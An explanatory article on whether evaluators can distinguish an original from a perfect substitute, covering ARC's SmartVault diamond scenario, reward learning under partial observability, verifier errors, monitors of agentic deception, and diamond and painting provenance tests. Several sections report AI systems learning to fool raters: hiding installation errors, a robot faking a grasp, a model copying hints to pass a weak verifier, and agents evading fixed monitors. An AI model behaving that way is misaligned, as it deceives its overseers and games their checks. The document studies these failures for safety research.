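# Whether an evaluator can tell an original from a perfect substitute

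## An evaluator, an original and a substitute

An outcome evaluator scores the result of work it takes no part in, using observations of that result. It may be a person, such as a building inspector, or a computer model that has learned to imitate people's judgments. Either can fail when somebody swaps an object for another that looks the same, because the evaluator may receive the same observations as if nobody had touched the original. Philosophers have long asked what makes a later object the same one as before, and museums and courts face the question in practice. AI safety researchers took it up because developers train AI systems on evaluators' scores. If swapping an object earns the same score as looking after it, training gives the system no incentive to look after it.

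### The guarded diamond

AI researchers usually pose the problem as a story about a vault. The story comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other parts that a controller can move). The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them instead.

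The system uses two models and a search procedure to choose its actions. The first model, a predictor, uses the camera's recent images to predict what the camera would show if the vault carried out a candidate sequence of actions. People judge from these predicted images whether the outcome is good, and the second model learns to predict their judgments. The search procedure then goes through a great many action sequences and picks one whose predicted images score well.

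People can follow some of the sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated for that, so people can judge them only by the predicted images. Suppose one plan traps the thief in a corridor and another lets the diamond be taken and leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal. Both plans lead to a picture of a diamond on a pedestal, so people approve both, the second model learns to score both alike, and the search has no basis for preferring the plan that protects the diamond. This can happen even if the AI system has no goal of removing the diamond, as long as the search covers both kinds of plan and the score doesn't distinguish them.

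Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that more cameras would help, but they don't rely on them because they want a method that works even in the worst case, and a sufficiently sophisticated plan might deceive every sensor at once. They also dislike the idea that an owner must keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the owner's own vault. Sending a person in to check doesn't solve the problem, since they count a human inspector as another sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. Because this argument is about guarantees, it leaves open how well a dozen good cameras would do against the AI systems that people build.

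Their own proposal was to train a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) challenges this proposal on theoretical grounds, arguing that a robustly capable agent is certain to generalise in undesirable ways if the evaluator makes errors in training that follow a learnable pattern.

### From history to score

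Four things in the vault are easy to run together:

history → end state → observation → score

The history is the sequence of events from the thief's arrival to the moment of judgment. It leads to an end state, which is the condition of the world when the evaluator judges, including what is on the pedestal and what is in the thief's bag. The end state produces an observation, which is everything the evaluator receives, in this case some camera images. The observation produces a score. Information can be lost at each step. Different histories can lead to the same end state, and different end states can produce the same images.

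*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) formalizes the distinction. Let τ be a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions through the final state. An ideal evaluator would apply a reward function R to τ itself, but a real one applies another function, R_obs, to a partial observation O(τ). Suppose the diamond stays in trajectory τ₁ and a fake replaces it in τ₂, and that O(τ₁) = O(τ₂). Then R_obs(O(τ₁)) = R_obs(O(τ₂)) for any function R_obs. A more attentive evaluator or a larger model would not help, because only a change in O, which determines what the evaluator observes, could make the scores differ. If the two observations are merely similar, there is a statistical limit on how often any evaluator can be right.

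In this notation the observation depends on the whole trajectory, not just its last state, but the row of arrows above omits this dependence. An evaluator may have a video of the events or a log that a machine wrote during them. Such process access adds an arrow directly from history to observation. The SmartVault's owner has some process access because the camera films the room throughout, although a thief can still act out of frame.

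### How human ratings become a score

Engineers call the second model in the vault a reward model, a learned function that turns observations into a score. They use the score to train an AI system or to select among its actions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a simple example. A simulated robot started by moving at random, and from time to time a person watched two short clips and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. The program looked for the reward function that best explained the person's choices, trained the robot to score highly on it, and showed the person more pairs of clips where its predictions were least certain. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, without anyone describing a backflip in code.

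The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. It gives each item i a score r_i and supposes that a judge prefers i to j with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

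In the vault example, raters compare a clip of the diamond with a clip of a fake that they cannot tell from it, so they pick each about half the time. The formula yields one half only when the two scores are equal, so a reward model that fits these raters well gives the fake and the diamond the same score. This holds even if some pixels differ between the clips, as long as those pixels don't affect the raters' choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that preference data are judgments and not ground truth, since a rater may, for instance, reward a confident answer that is wrong.

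The 2017 project produced a small version of the fake diamond. OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp objects, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this without changing the raters, by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that the raters could judge depth.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this kind of training favours in general. In their model, a person receives observations, forms a belief about the events that produced them, and prefers whichever option has the higher expected value under that belief. Their example is an AI assistant that installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user will never see them. A user who finds no error message cannot know whether the assistant left the system alone or botched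 the installation and hid the evidence. If the user tends to assume the first, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when each state always gives the same observation, standard training favours whatever looks best to the person. A system that looks best but is not the best must overstate its results more than the best one would, or sacrifice some real performance to make a good impression, or both.

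They also describe an exception. A person who knew exactly how the system chooses its actions, and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, would give feedback that was right on average even without observing anything. They acknowledge that this case is unrealistic, but it shows that an evaluator can draw on what it already knows about how the result came about, as well as on what it observes.

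Arrangements much like the SmartVault now exist. Wu and Gao (2026), in *OSCAR*, built a video model that predicts what a camera will show if a robot arm makes given movements. GPT-5 receives only 32 frames of each predicted video and the task instruction, and judges whether the task succeeded. They tested GPT-5 on 100 videos of real robots that people had already labelled, and it agreed with the labels on 78. It accepted about one in ten of the failures and rejected about a third of the successes, so it erred towards caution. *RoboReward* (2026) shows another judge, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, making both kinds of error. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt to pull out a drawer that stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to another attempt in which the drawer opened. In both cases the judge misread evidence that was in the frames, whereas in the SmartVault the evidence never reaches the evaluator.

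In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on ten frames spread across each robot's attempt, plus final frames from any other cameras. Success depended only on the end state, yet the judge did worse on unfamiliar robots and laboratories when it received only the final frame. The chance that it ranked a random success above a random failure fell from 0.89 to 0.78. Seeing the process in earlier frames evidently helps a judge work out an end state that the final frame shows poorly. Sometimes even the whole video is not enough. The person who labelled 200 videos from the robotics community could not call 65 of them either a success or a failure.

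### The apricot and the strawberry

The question predates the vault. It appeared in the 2010s on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, wrote many of the pages about alignment. In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, people want an AI to put one real apricot on a plate, but they train it on the signal from a button, which an observer presses on seeing an apricot there. This works while the signal coincides with a real apricot, but fails once the AI can easily make fake apricots that fool the observer or can get control of the button.

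Yudkowsky's 2016 page *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes the problem from the teacher's perspective. A teacher shows an AI strawberries through a webcam. The AI receives a pattern of pixels, and the teacher wants to convey that a strawberry is a cause of the pattern. An AI that learns the pattern itself as its goal might satisfy that goal by holding a picture up to the webcam.

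A companion page, Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, explains why more examples do not settle the matter. Each training label results from a chain of causes: a farm grows a strawberry, one person carries it to a pedestal, and a second person sees it, takes it for a strawberry and presses a button. Several concepts sort the examples equally well, including "strawberry", "object that comes from a strawberry farm" and "thing that makes the second person think of a strawberry". A realistic plastic strawberry satisfies the last. That concept can even fit the labels better than "strawberry" does, because it also covers cases where the second person was mistaken.

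The concepts "strawberry" and "object that comes from a strawberry farm" also differ, because a real strawberry assembled in a laboratory fits only the first. The Arbital pages do not dwell on this case. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* is concerned with a concept good enough for giving somebody a strawberry, one that distinguishes edible strawberries from plastic ones. Whether the strawberry came from a farm hardly matters for that purpose, but the origin of the diamond may matter.

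### Hidden differences and differences in history alone

A piece of cut glass substituted for a diamond looks the same on camera, but its present physical properties are different, and a jeweller holding it would find the difference in moments. An evaluator could detect this kind of substitute, at least in principle, by examining the end state more closely.

Another substitute might differ from the original only in its past. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a sequel to the 2021 report, describes a robber who swaps the stone between two frames of video, at first for a fake and then for a perfect replica "down to the position of each atom". No test of the replica could distinguish it from the original, because the two stones differ only in where they were an hour ago. ARC's answer is to ask why the stone on camera looks as it did before, which is a question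 about causes rather than the stone's composition.

A swap can leave the pedestal just as it was and still change the rest of the world, since the original diamond is now somewhere else. Whether the situations before and after the swap differ only in their history therefore depends on whether one draws the boundary around the stone, the room or everything there is. A substitute is also perfect only for a particular evaluator, one who can make no observation that separates it from the original. Cut glass may be a perfect substitute for an owner who watches through a camera but a poor one for the jeweller.

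Three cases make the distinction concrete:

- A thief takes a diamond and leaves another diamond of the same cut and weight. The owner still has a real diamond, and probably one worth as much. Natural stones differ in their inner flaws, so an ordinary swap of this kind also leaves a hidden difference, and only an ideal replica would remove it.
- Kidnappers take a person and leave a double. Christiano and colleagues place this among a range of deceptions that all look normal on camera, from a moving picture held in front of the lens, through actors trained to seem happy, to the original person with some neurons under the control of tiny computers. Unlike a stone, a person can answer questions, and so can a well-prepared double.
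- A bowl in a museum falls and breaks, and a restorer rebuilds it so well that visitors see the bowl in the catalogue photograph. If the restorer used the old shards, the material is largely the same and the shape was lost for a time. If the restorer cast a new bowl from a scan, the shape survives and the material does not.

For some goals, it does not matter whether an object is the original or a substitute. If someone asks for an apricot on a plate, the goal is still met after a stranger swaps the apricot for another. Other goals, such as "keep this person safe", are about a particular individual, and replacing that person with a healthy double does not fulfil them, even if the evaluator is satisfied with what it sees. To judge such a goal, an evaluator needs some way to tell the original from the substitute. It may be able to do so from the final state of the world, or it may have to observe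 events as they happen.

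## What it means that an evaluator cannot tell two objects apart

A substitute is perfect only for a particular evaluator, so a precise definition must start with what that evaluator observes. Suppose the vault's owner always examines whatever is on the pedestal in the same way. The results will vary a little because the light changes and the camera adds noise, so each object produces a probability distribution over possible observations. Call this distribution P for the original and Q for a substitute. The owner cannot tell the two apart if P = Q, meaning that every possible observation is as likely with the substitute as with the original.

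Photographs of the two stones may still differ in thousands of pixels, but those differences don't help the owner tell the stones apart if two photographs of the original would differ in the same ways just as often. P and Q also cover all the evidence the evaluator has, so an owner who remembers yesterday's stone has a different P and Q from a visitor who has never seen it.

### Instrument, time and permitted tests

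Whether an evaluator can tell two objects apart depends partly on its instrument, as human colour vision shows. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* explains that a cone cell responds to light without preserving its wavelength. People with ordinary vision have three kinds of cone, so each colour reaches the brain as three signals. Pure light at 580 nanometres can therefore look the same yellow as a suitable mixture of light at 560 and 620. The brain cannot recover the information the cones lost, but different lighting can reveal a difference between surfaces. For example, two fabrics that reflect light differently can match under a shop's lamps and clash at home.

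Whether an evaluator can tell two objects apart also depends on how long the evaluator looks. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to tell AI-generated images from photographs, with viewing times set at random. They were right 72% of the time after one second and 77% after five. Their accuracy on the AI-generated images kept rising, to 82% at twenty seconds, but levelled off on the real photographs.

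The 165 people in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) did much worse, averaging about 54%. A score this close to one half shows that these people, judging as they did, found little that helped them tell the two kinds of image apart. It doesn't show that the two kinds gave identical observations, and a better judge might find more in the same images. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%, and people who took longer did better, although they chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful.

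Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, build the permitted tests into the definition. They consider a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. A medical board receives patients' files with outcomes attached, which are either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random using the program's probabilities. The program passes if, for every test A in a stated collection,

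$$\left|\Pr[A = 1 \mid \text{real outcomes}] - \Pr[A = 1 \mid \text{simulated outcomes}]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. With every possible test in the collection and ε at zero, this comes back to P = Q.

The board may have only the files, or it may also see the program's predictions for those patients, query the program about any patient, or read its code. Dwork and colleagues show that a fairly small program can satisfy a board that has only the files, or the files and the predictions. If the board can also query the program or read its code, the program may have to be enormously larger, under plausible assumptions about which computations are hard. They take this as a scientific reason to let auditors query such programs rather than giving them only past predictions.

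Limited computing power can by itself prevent an evaluator from telling two objects apart. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation on their files can separate the two groups. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance is then wrong about every patient, but no board with realistic computers can refute it. Similarly, every evaluator that anyone could build might be unable to tell a substitute from the original, even though P and Q differ.

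### The least possible error

Most substitutes are neither perfect nor obvious, so it helps to measure how far apart P and Q are. The usual measure is the total variation distance. Consider every event the evaluator could watch for, such as "the alarm rings" or "the stone looks brighter on its left side", and work out how much more often it happens with one object than with the other. The largest gap is the distance. It is 0 when P = Q, and 1 when the two objects never produce the same observation. *Rates of convergence for robust geometric inference* (2015) gives the definition in symbols, together with an equivalent form that uses the densities p and q:

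$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |p - q|$$

Now suppose a swap is exactly as likely as no swap, and the evaluator must say which has happened. However elaborate the reasoning, it amounts to choosing a set A of observations that will lead the evaluator to answer "swapped". Such a rule has two error probabilities, as *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) sets out for tests in general. It condemns an original with probability P(A), and it passes a substitute with probability 1 − Q(A). Each case arises half the time, so the overall error is

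$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(A) + 1 - Q(A)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - (Q(A) - P(A))\right] \ge \frac{1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}$$

The inequality holds because the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most the total variation distance. An evaluator reaches the limit by answering "swapped" whenever the observation is more likely with the substitute than with the original. If P = Q, the limit is one half, so no strategy is more accurate than tossing a coin.

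Suppose a test sounds an alarm for 90% of substitutes and 5% of originals. If the evaluator learns only whether the alarm sounded, the distance is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the lowest possible error is (1 − 0.85)/2, or 7.5%. The evaluator achieves this by trusting the alarm, which is wrong for 5% of originals and 10% of substitutes.

Swaps are usually rarer than one in two. If the chance of a swap is 10%, then a thousand vaults would on average divide like this:

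| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Original | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

An alarm raises the chance of a swap from 10% to 90/135, or about 67%, so a third of the alarms are false. Silence lowers it to 10/865, or about 1.2%. If swaps were half as common, the original would still be slightly more likely than the substitute after an alarm. Overall accuracy is a poor guide in such cases, because someone who always answers "original" without looking at the pedestal is right 90% of the time.

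The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of a swap begin at 1 to 9. An alarm is 18 times as likely with a substitute as with an original, so it multiplies the odds by 18 and makes them 2 to 1. A second alarm would make them 36 to 1 if the two tests' errors are independent. Often they aren't, since an unusual flaw that sets off the alarm once will probably do so again. When P = Q, every observation is as likely with a substitute as with an original, so it multiplies the odds by 1. The odds then stay at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, however many observations the evaluator makes.

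### Identical inputs in training

A reward model gives identical inputs one score, which depends on the mix of labels in its training data. Suppose those data include a thousand identical images of a diamond on a pedestal. A jeweller has examined every stone by hand and labelled 900 of the images 1, for an original, and 100 of them 0, for a fake. Training with squared error looks for the output f that minimises

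$$0.9\,(1 - f)^2 + 0.1\,f^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives −1.8(1 − f) + 0.2f = 0, so f = 0.9. The model gives 0.9 to both the original and the fake, although every label was correct.

More data of the same kind or a larger model would only estimate the 0.9 more precisely, and more careful raters could not improve on the jeweller's labels. A different proportion of fakes would change both stones' scores equally. The model can score the stones differently only if it receives more information about them, such as the jeweller's measurements.

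*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar result for language models that learn from automatic checks. The checker, or verifier, might run a model's code against some tests, and it sometimes accepts a wrong answer. The proof covers a monitor that can read the whole training record, including every answer, every verdict and the model's parameters. The paper compares a case in which all the accepted answers are right with one in which some are wrong. The verifier responds identically in both, so the record has the same distribution and any monitor raises the alarm equally often. Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not help the monitor identify them. For any particular answer, the monitor mislabels it at least half the time under some possibility consistent with the record.

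The result applies to monitors whose only information about correctness comes from the verifier's verdicts. A monitor that could work through the problem itself would have additional information.

### What a rater's beliefs add

People who rate an AI system's work often know that they see only part of it. Lang and colleagues were the first to treat this case formally. They showed what goes wrong when training ignores the rater's limited view, and asked how much a learner could recover if it knew exactly what the rater believes. They represent these beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each thing the rater might observe and a column for each sequence of events that might have produced it. If G lists how much each sequence is truly worth to the rater, then the rater judges observations by B·G, the average value of the sequences weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is.

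A small example shows what this leaves open. On seeing a diamond on the pedestal and hearing no alarm, a rater believes that the stone is the original with 90% probability. The rater values an original at 1 and a fake at 0, and so rates the scene 0.9. A learner that knows the belief can write a for the value of an original and b for that of a fake, and conclude that

$$0.9a + 0.1b = 0.9$$

The true values solve this equation, but so do a = 0.9 and b = 0.9, and so do a = 0 and b = 9, which would describe someone who places no value on diamonds and values fakes highly. People with any of these three sets of values would give the same rating. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "partial identifiability" for cases where several rewards fit the feedback equally well.

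Lang and colleagues show that comparisons between observations determine G only up to a constant and any member of the set ker B ∩ im Γ, which they call the ambiguity. The set ker B contains the changes in value that average to zero under every belief in the matrix, and im Γ contains the changes that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. If only the zero change belongs to both, the feedback determines everything that matters for choosing a policy.

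The ambiguity can disappear when the rater's beliefs vary enough. Suppose the rater also judges a scene in which the alarm is ringing. The rater now thinks there is a one-third probability that the stone is the original, and gives a rating of one third. This gives the learner a second equation, a/3 + 2b/3 = 1/3, and the only solution to both equations is a = 1 and b = 0.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a general condition of this kind. They think it unrealistic that people hold beliefs about whole sequences of events, so they describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". The ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater would believe in after some observation. The learner can then learn correctly even from a mistaken rater.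 For example, if the rater praises a robot whose hand is only in front of the ball, and the learner knows that the rater believes the hand is holding it, the learner can attribute the praise to holding the ball.

Lang and colleagues' examples differ in whether the values remain ambiguous. In one, the assistant can hide error messages, so a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Feedback therefore can't reveal separate values for the two cases. In another, the assistant chooses how much detail to log, and the user's beliefs determine the values completely. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations based on these examples. Standard training never found the best behaviour, but training that took account of the user's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because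 the theory had left the values ambiguous.

The learner's model of the rater will never be exact. Lang and colleagues prove that where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. If the learner in the diamond example wrongly assumed the rater was 95% sure of the silent scene instead of 90%, it would infer about 0.95 for an original and 0.03 for a fake. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies the related case where the learner's model of how the world changes is only approximately right.

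Knowing exactly what the rater wants doesn't reveal which stone is on the pedestal. Lang and colleagues assume that the system in training, unlike the rater, observes the full state of the world, so it can apply the recovered values to what it observes. A reward model that receives only the picture could have the correct values, 1 for an original and 0 for a fake, and would still have to give both pictures 0.9.

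Missing information is, by itself, weak evidence that an assistant is deceiving a rater. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines an assistant that shares all of a person's goals and finds three distinct incentives for it to take an action that leaves the person with less information. However, the paper also proves that there is always an optimal overall policy that avoids such interference.

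### Watching and testing

An evaluator who can act, rather than only observe, has more options, but only some actions help tell two objects apart. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) gives the example of a freight planner who believes that one late delivery on a route makes the next one likely to be late too, and so avoids the route for a while after every late delivery. The planner's records contain many late deliveries but no shipment sent just after one, so they fit the belief and its opposite equally well. More records of the same kind won't help, but sending one shipment just after a late delivery would test the belief.

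Murjani and Patel use a simple maze to show that a tester can visit every memory state in one model of the maze without learning whether that model or a rival is correct. At each step the tester either waits or runs to the end of a corridor. Waiting shows "left" or "right" at random. In the first model, the maze stores the first result, and running reveals it again. In the second, running gives another random result. A tester who always waits passes through every memory state in the first model, but both models predict the same observations from waiting, so the odds between them don't change. If the tester waits once, sees "left", then runs and sees "right", the first model is refuted.

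By the general theorem, a tester can tell two models apart only if it has some chance of reaching a situation where the models predict different results for an action, and of then taking that action. An owner who watches a diamond by camera for a year is like the tester who always waits. Touching the stone with a heat probe could distinguish diamond from glass, because the two conduct heat differently, but it would not expose an atom-for-atom replica.

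Murjani and Patel also wrote a program that takes two models and a tester's habits, and either finds the shortest experiment that would separate the models or certifies that a tester with those habits never will. In all four of their test environments, the usual way of acting could not separate the models. Random actions were enough when the missing experiment took a few steps, but their chance of success roughly halved with each further step. With five attempts at an eight-step experiment, a designed test gathered about fifty times as much evidence as random actions, measured on a logarithmic scale. In one environment, the tester had to take two different actions in order, and neither was informative alone, so a tester who always chose the most promising next action never found the experiment. The program needs both models written down in advance, which limits its use against a fraud that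 nobody has thought of.

An active test can reveal a difference that the evaluator cannot see. Cryptographers illustrate this with a colour-blind man, Victor, who has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. A friend who sees colours says that they differ. Victor shows her one ball, puts it behind his back, secretly either swaps it for the other or keeps it, then shows her a ball again and asks whether he swapped. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. If she is right every time, Victor can be almost certain that the balls differ, because he made the secret choices himself. He still doesn't learn which one is red, and an owner who tried this with two stones wouldn't learn which was the original.

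### Substitutes selected to pass

The test in the worked example misses 10% of the substitutes used to measure it, but a search for high scores draws from a different mixture. If each kind of fake independently has a 10% chance of escaping the test, a search that tries fifty kinds has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one that escapes, which it will keep. Suppose a tenth of vaults now contain such a fake. Out of 1,000 vaults, the test fails to flag all 100 fakes and correctly passes 855 originals. The chance of a swap in a vault the test doesn't flag is now about 10.5% instead of 1.2%, slightly higher than before the test. Benchmark scores measured on ordinary cases can be too high for the same reason.

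*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* restates one of Lang and colleagues' results as an inequality that makes this plain. Let J(π) be the true value of a way of acting π, J_obs(π) its average score, and Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) the amount by which the score flatters it. If π* is truly best but the inferior π_obs gets the highest score, then

$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \Delta(\pi^*) \ge J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})$$

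If a worse object wins on score, the evaluator's errors must favor it by at least as much as it falls short in real value. A search for the highest score therefore tends to select the objects the evaluator is most mistaken about.

Moya and colleagues produced an extreme case with a small language model. The model had to replace a series of digits according to rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits of its answer. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The model first learned from examples that included as many copied hints as correct answers, and was then trained on the verifier's score. After twenty rounds of this second training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

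One response is to let the evaluator adapt too. *Mitigating Agentic Deception* trains a monitor that reads the full record of what an AI agent did, rewarding it for pointing out deceptions that a separate verifier can confirm. The monitor keeps learning as the agent changes, because a strong agent can learn to get around a fixed monitor. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, this method raised success without deception by 39.8% over the strongest alternative. The monitor has process access, so its input differs from that of an evaluator who sees only the outcome. It can still expose only what the record contains.

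Moya and colleagues instead audited some or all of the accepted answers and gave the training procedure their true labels. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's final answers were correct. When they audited a quarter, 95.2% were. These audits were never wrong. An auditor who could miss some bad answers would give the search something new to exploit.

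## Physical traces of the past and the limits of copying

A jeweller who can spot cut glass may still miss differences that a laboratory can detect. Whether a substitute could be perfect even for an evaluator with the best instruments depends on the traces an object carries. These are physical effects of its past that nobody placed there as evidence. A trace helps only if other histories would have left the object in a different condition. For example, tweezer marks on a diamond are poor evidence of theft if the owner's staff also handle it with tweezers.

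### Natural and laboratory-grown diamonds

Manufacturers now grow real diamonds, so tests that detect glass imitations don't detect them. In high-pressure, high-temperature growth (HPHT), carbon dissolves in molten metal and crystallises on a small diamond seed. In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), a plasma of hydrogen and a gas such as methane deposits carbon on the seed in layers. Both methods leave traces of conditions that don't occur underground.

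Testing for nitrogen is a quick way to screen colourless diamonds for laboratory-grown stones. Most natural diamonds take up nitrogen as they grow, and the atoms gather into clusters. Growers keep nitrogen out of colourless stones because it turns them yellow. Infrared tests therefore detect nitrogen in about 99% of natural colourless diamonds but not in laboratory-grown ones. A screening machine can pass stones with nitrogen clusters as natural and refer the rest to a laboratory.

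The laboratory can then examine the crystal under deep ultraviolet light, which makes its defects glow and reveals how it grew. CVD stones often show bands where the grower stopped and restarted the process, and HPHT stones show blocks that grew outwards in different directions. Many natural diamonds have concentric layers from successive pulses of fluid.

Some of these traces are fading as manufacturing changes. Silicon from the quartz windows of CVD reactors used to give a characteristic signal, which is now weak or absent in more and more stones. A low dose of radiation can remove the afterglow typical of HPHT stones. Researchers have grown a CVD layer on natural diamonds that contained nitrogen, and these hybrids passed the standard screens, although ultraviolet imaging identified them. Laboratories can still separate natural from grown stones by combining several tests, but if a grown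 stone passed them all, their records would not show the error.

### The mine a diamond came from

It is much harder to tell where a natural diamond was mined. In *Methods and Challenges of Establishing the Geographic Origin of Diamonds*, Smith, Smit and Shirey (2022) reviewed attempts to work this out from the stone alone and concluded that none had found characteristics that would identify the source of a random diamond.

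They explain that a diamond's properties are "a function of geology, not geography". Most gem diamonds grew 150 to 200 kilometres down, in similar rocks and from similar fluids, wherever they later reached the surface. Magma often carried up stones from several growth events and left them in one deposit. Diamonds from the same mine can therefore differ sharply, while diamonds from two distant Canadian deposits were strikingly similar.

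Nitrogen content can vary tenfold inside a single diamond, and one deposit can contain the worldwide range of carbon isotopes (forms of carbon whose atoms differ in weight). Traces of other elements help identify the origin of rubies and sapphires, but diamond's tight crystal lattice excludes most of them, often leaving only parts per trillion. Only two laboratories had measured these traces rigorously in gem-quality diamonds, with a technique that burns a pit half a millimetre wide and can take more than 20 hours. Smith and colleagues don't expect better instruments to identify a diamond's mine, because even the precise measurements overlap from mine to mine.

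Some diamonds give useful clues about where they were mined. For example, the Argyle mine in Australia was almost the only source of certain blue to violet diamonds. Groups of stones are also easier to trace than single ones, because a small difference between the averages of two mines can be clear across fifty stones but too small to help identify the source of one. JCK's *The Origin of Diamonds Can Be Fingerprinted, Study Shows* describes a laser method that works on parcels of rough diamonds from one place, preferably 50 or more at a time.

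*Traceability of Diamonds Using UV-VIS-NIR Spectroscopy*, a more recent attempt from 2025, used the way diamonds absorb and scatter light to compare 44 stones from the Cullinan mine in South Africa with nine from the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Cullinan stones contained 41 to 185 parts per million of nitrogen and the Congolese stones 204 to 336. The researchers matched 12 diamonds of unknown origin to these groups, ten to Cullinan and two to Congo. Nobody could check these matches, and the 12 stones might have come from a third place. Since Smith and colleagues report that nitrogen levels overlap completely among diamonds worldwide, the gap between the two groups may not hold in larger samples. The researchers recommend the method for narrowing down possible sources and don't promise certainty.

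A diamond can be unique without containing any evidence of which mine it came from. A one-carat stone contains about 10²² carbon atoms, roughly 1% of them the heavier isotope carbon-13, and no two stones are likely to have the same arrangement of atoms. But a unique feature identifies a stone only to someone who recorded it earlier, and recent practical advances rely on such earlier examinations. When the Gemological Institute of America introduced a report on the origin of polished diamonds, it required the owner to submit the rough stone as well, so that it could match the two (GIA, 2019). JCK reports that De Beers scans its diamonds before and after mixing stones from different countries, and matches the scans. By May 2026, De Beers' tracking platform Tracr had registered more than five million rough diamonds at their source (GIA, 2026).

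Hossenlopp, in *DiaDNA*, describes an automated system that compares scans of rough and polished stones to catch swaps made between the two scans, and reports that it was 96% accurate in GIA's tests. Suppose this figure applies equally to swapped and unswapped stones, and that thieves swap one stone in a thousand. Out of a thousand stones, about 41 would fail to match, and only one of those would be a real swap.

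The European Union bans Russian diamonds, but customs laboratories have no reliable test for identifying them, so the law relies on documents. The European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) explains how importers must prove that a stone is not from a Russian mine. For polished natural stones of half a carat or more, they need a signed statement of origin, with evidence such as invoices and transport documents.

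### Bomb carbon in paint

A painting often gives better evidence of its age because some of its materials come from plants. Plants take carbon from the air, including a little radioactive carbon-14, which decays at a known rate. Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and early 1960s sharply raised the amount of carbon-14 in the air. Plants that grew afterwards took up the excess, and it remains in the paint oil pressed from their seeds.

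Hendriks, Hajdas and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating*, tested radiocarbon dating on a picture whose true date they knew. It bears the signature "Sarah Honn" and the date 5 May 1866, but Robert Trotter, who forged 52 paintings, admitted at his trial that he had painted it in 1985. Older dating methods needed milligrams of material, enough to damage a valuable picture. Hendriks and colleagues used a canvas fibre and a fleck of paint weighing less than 200 micrograms. According to *Exposing modern forgers* (2019), a news release from ETH Zurich, the method needs a spot with only inorganic pigments, so that the carbon comes from the oil. Chemical treatment then purifies the sample until about ten micrograms of carbon remain.

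Physics Today's *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art* (2019) dates the canvas to between the late 1600s and the mid-1900s, a range that includes 1866, so the canvas gave no sign of forgery. But the oil in the paint contained too much carbon-14 to come from seeds harvested before the bomb tests. The level matched seeds from either 1958–1961, when carbon-14 in the air was rising, or 1983–1989, when it was falling. Both periods rule out 1866, which means Trotter had put new paint on an old canvas.

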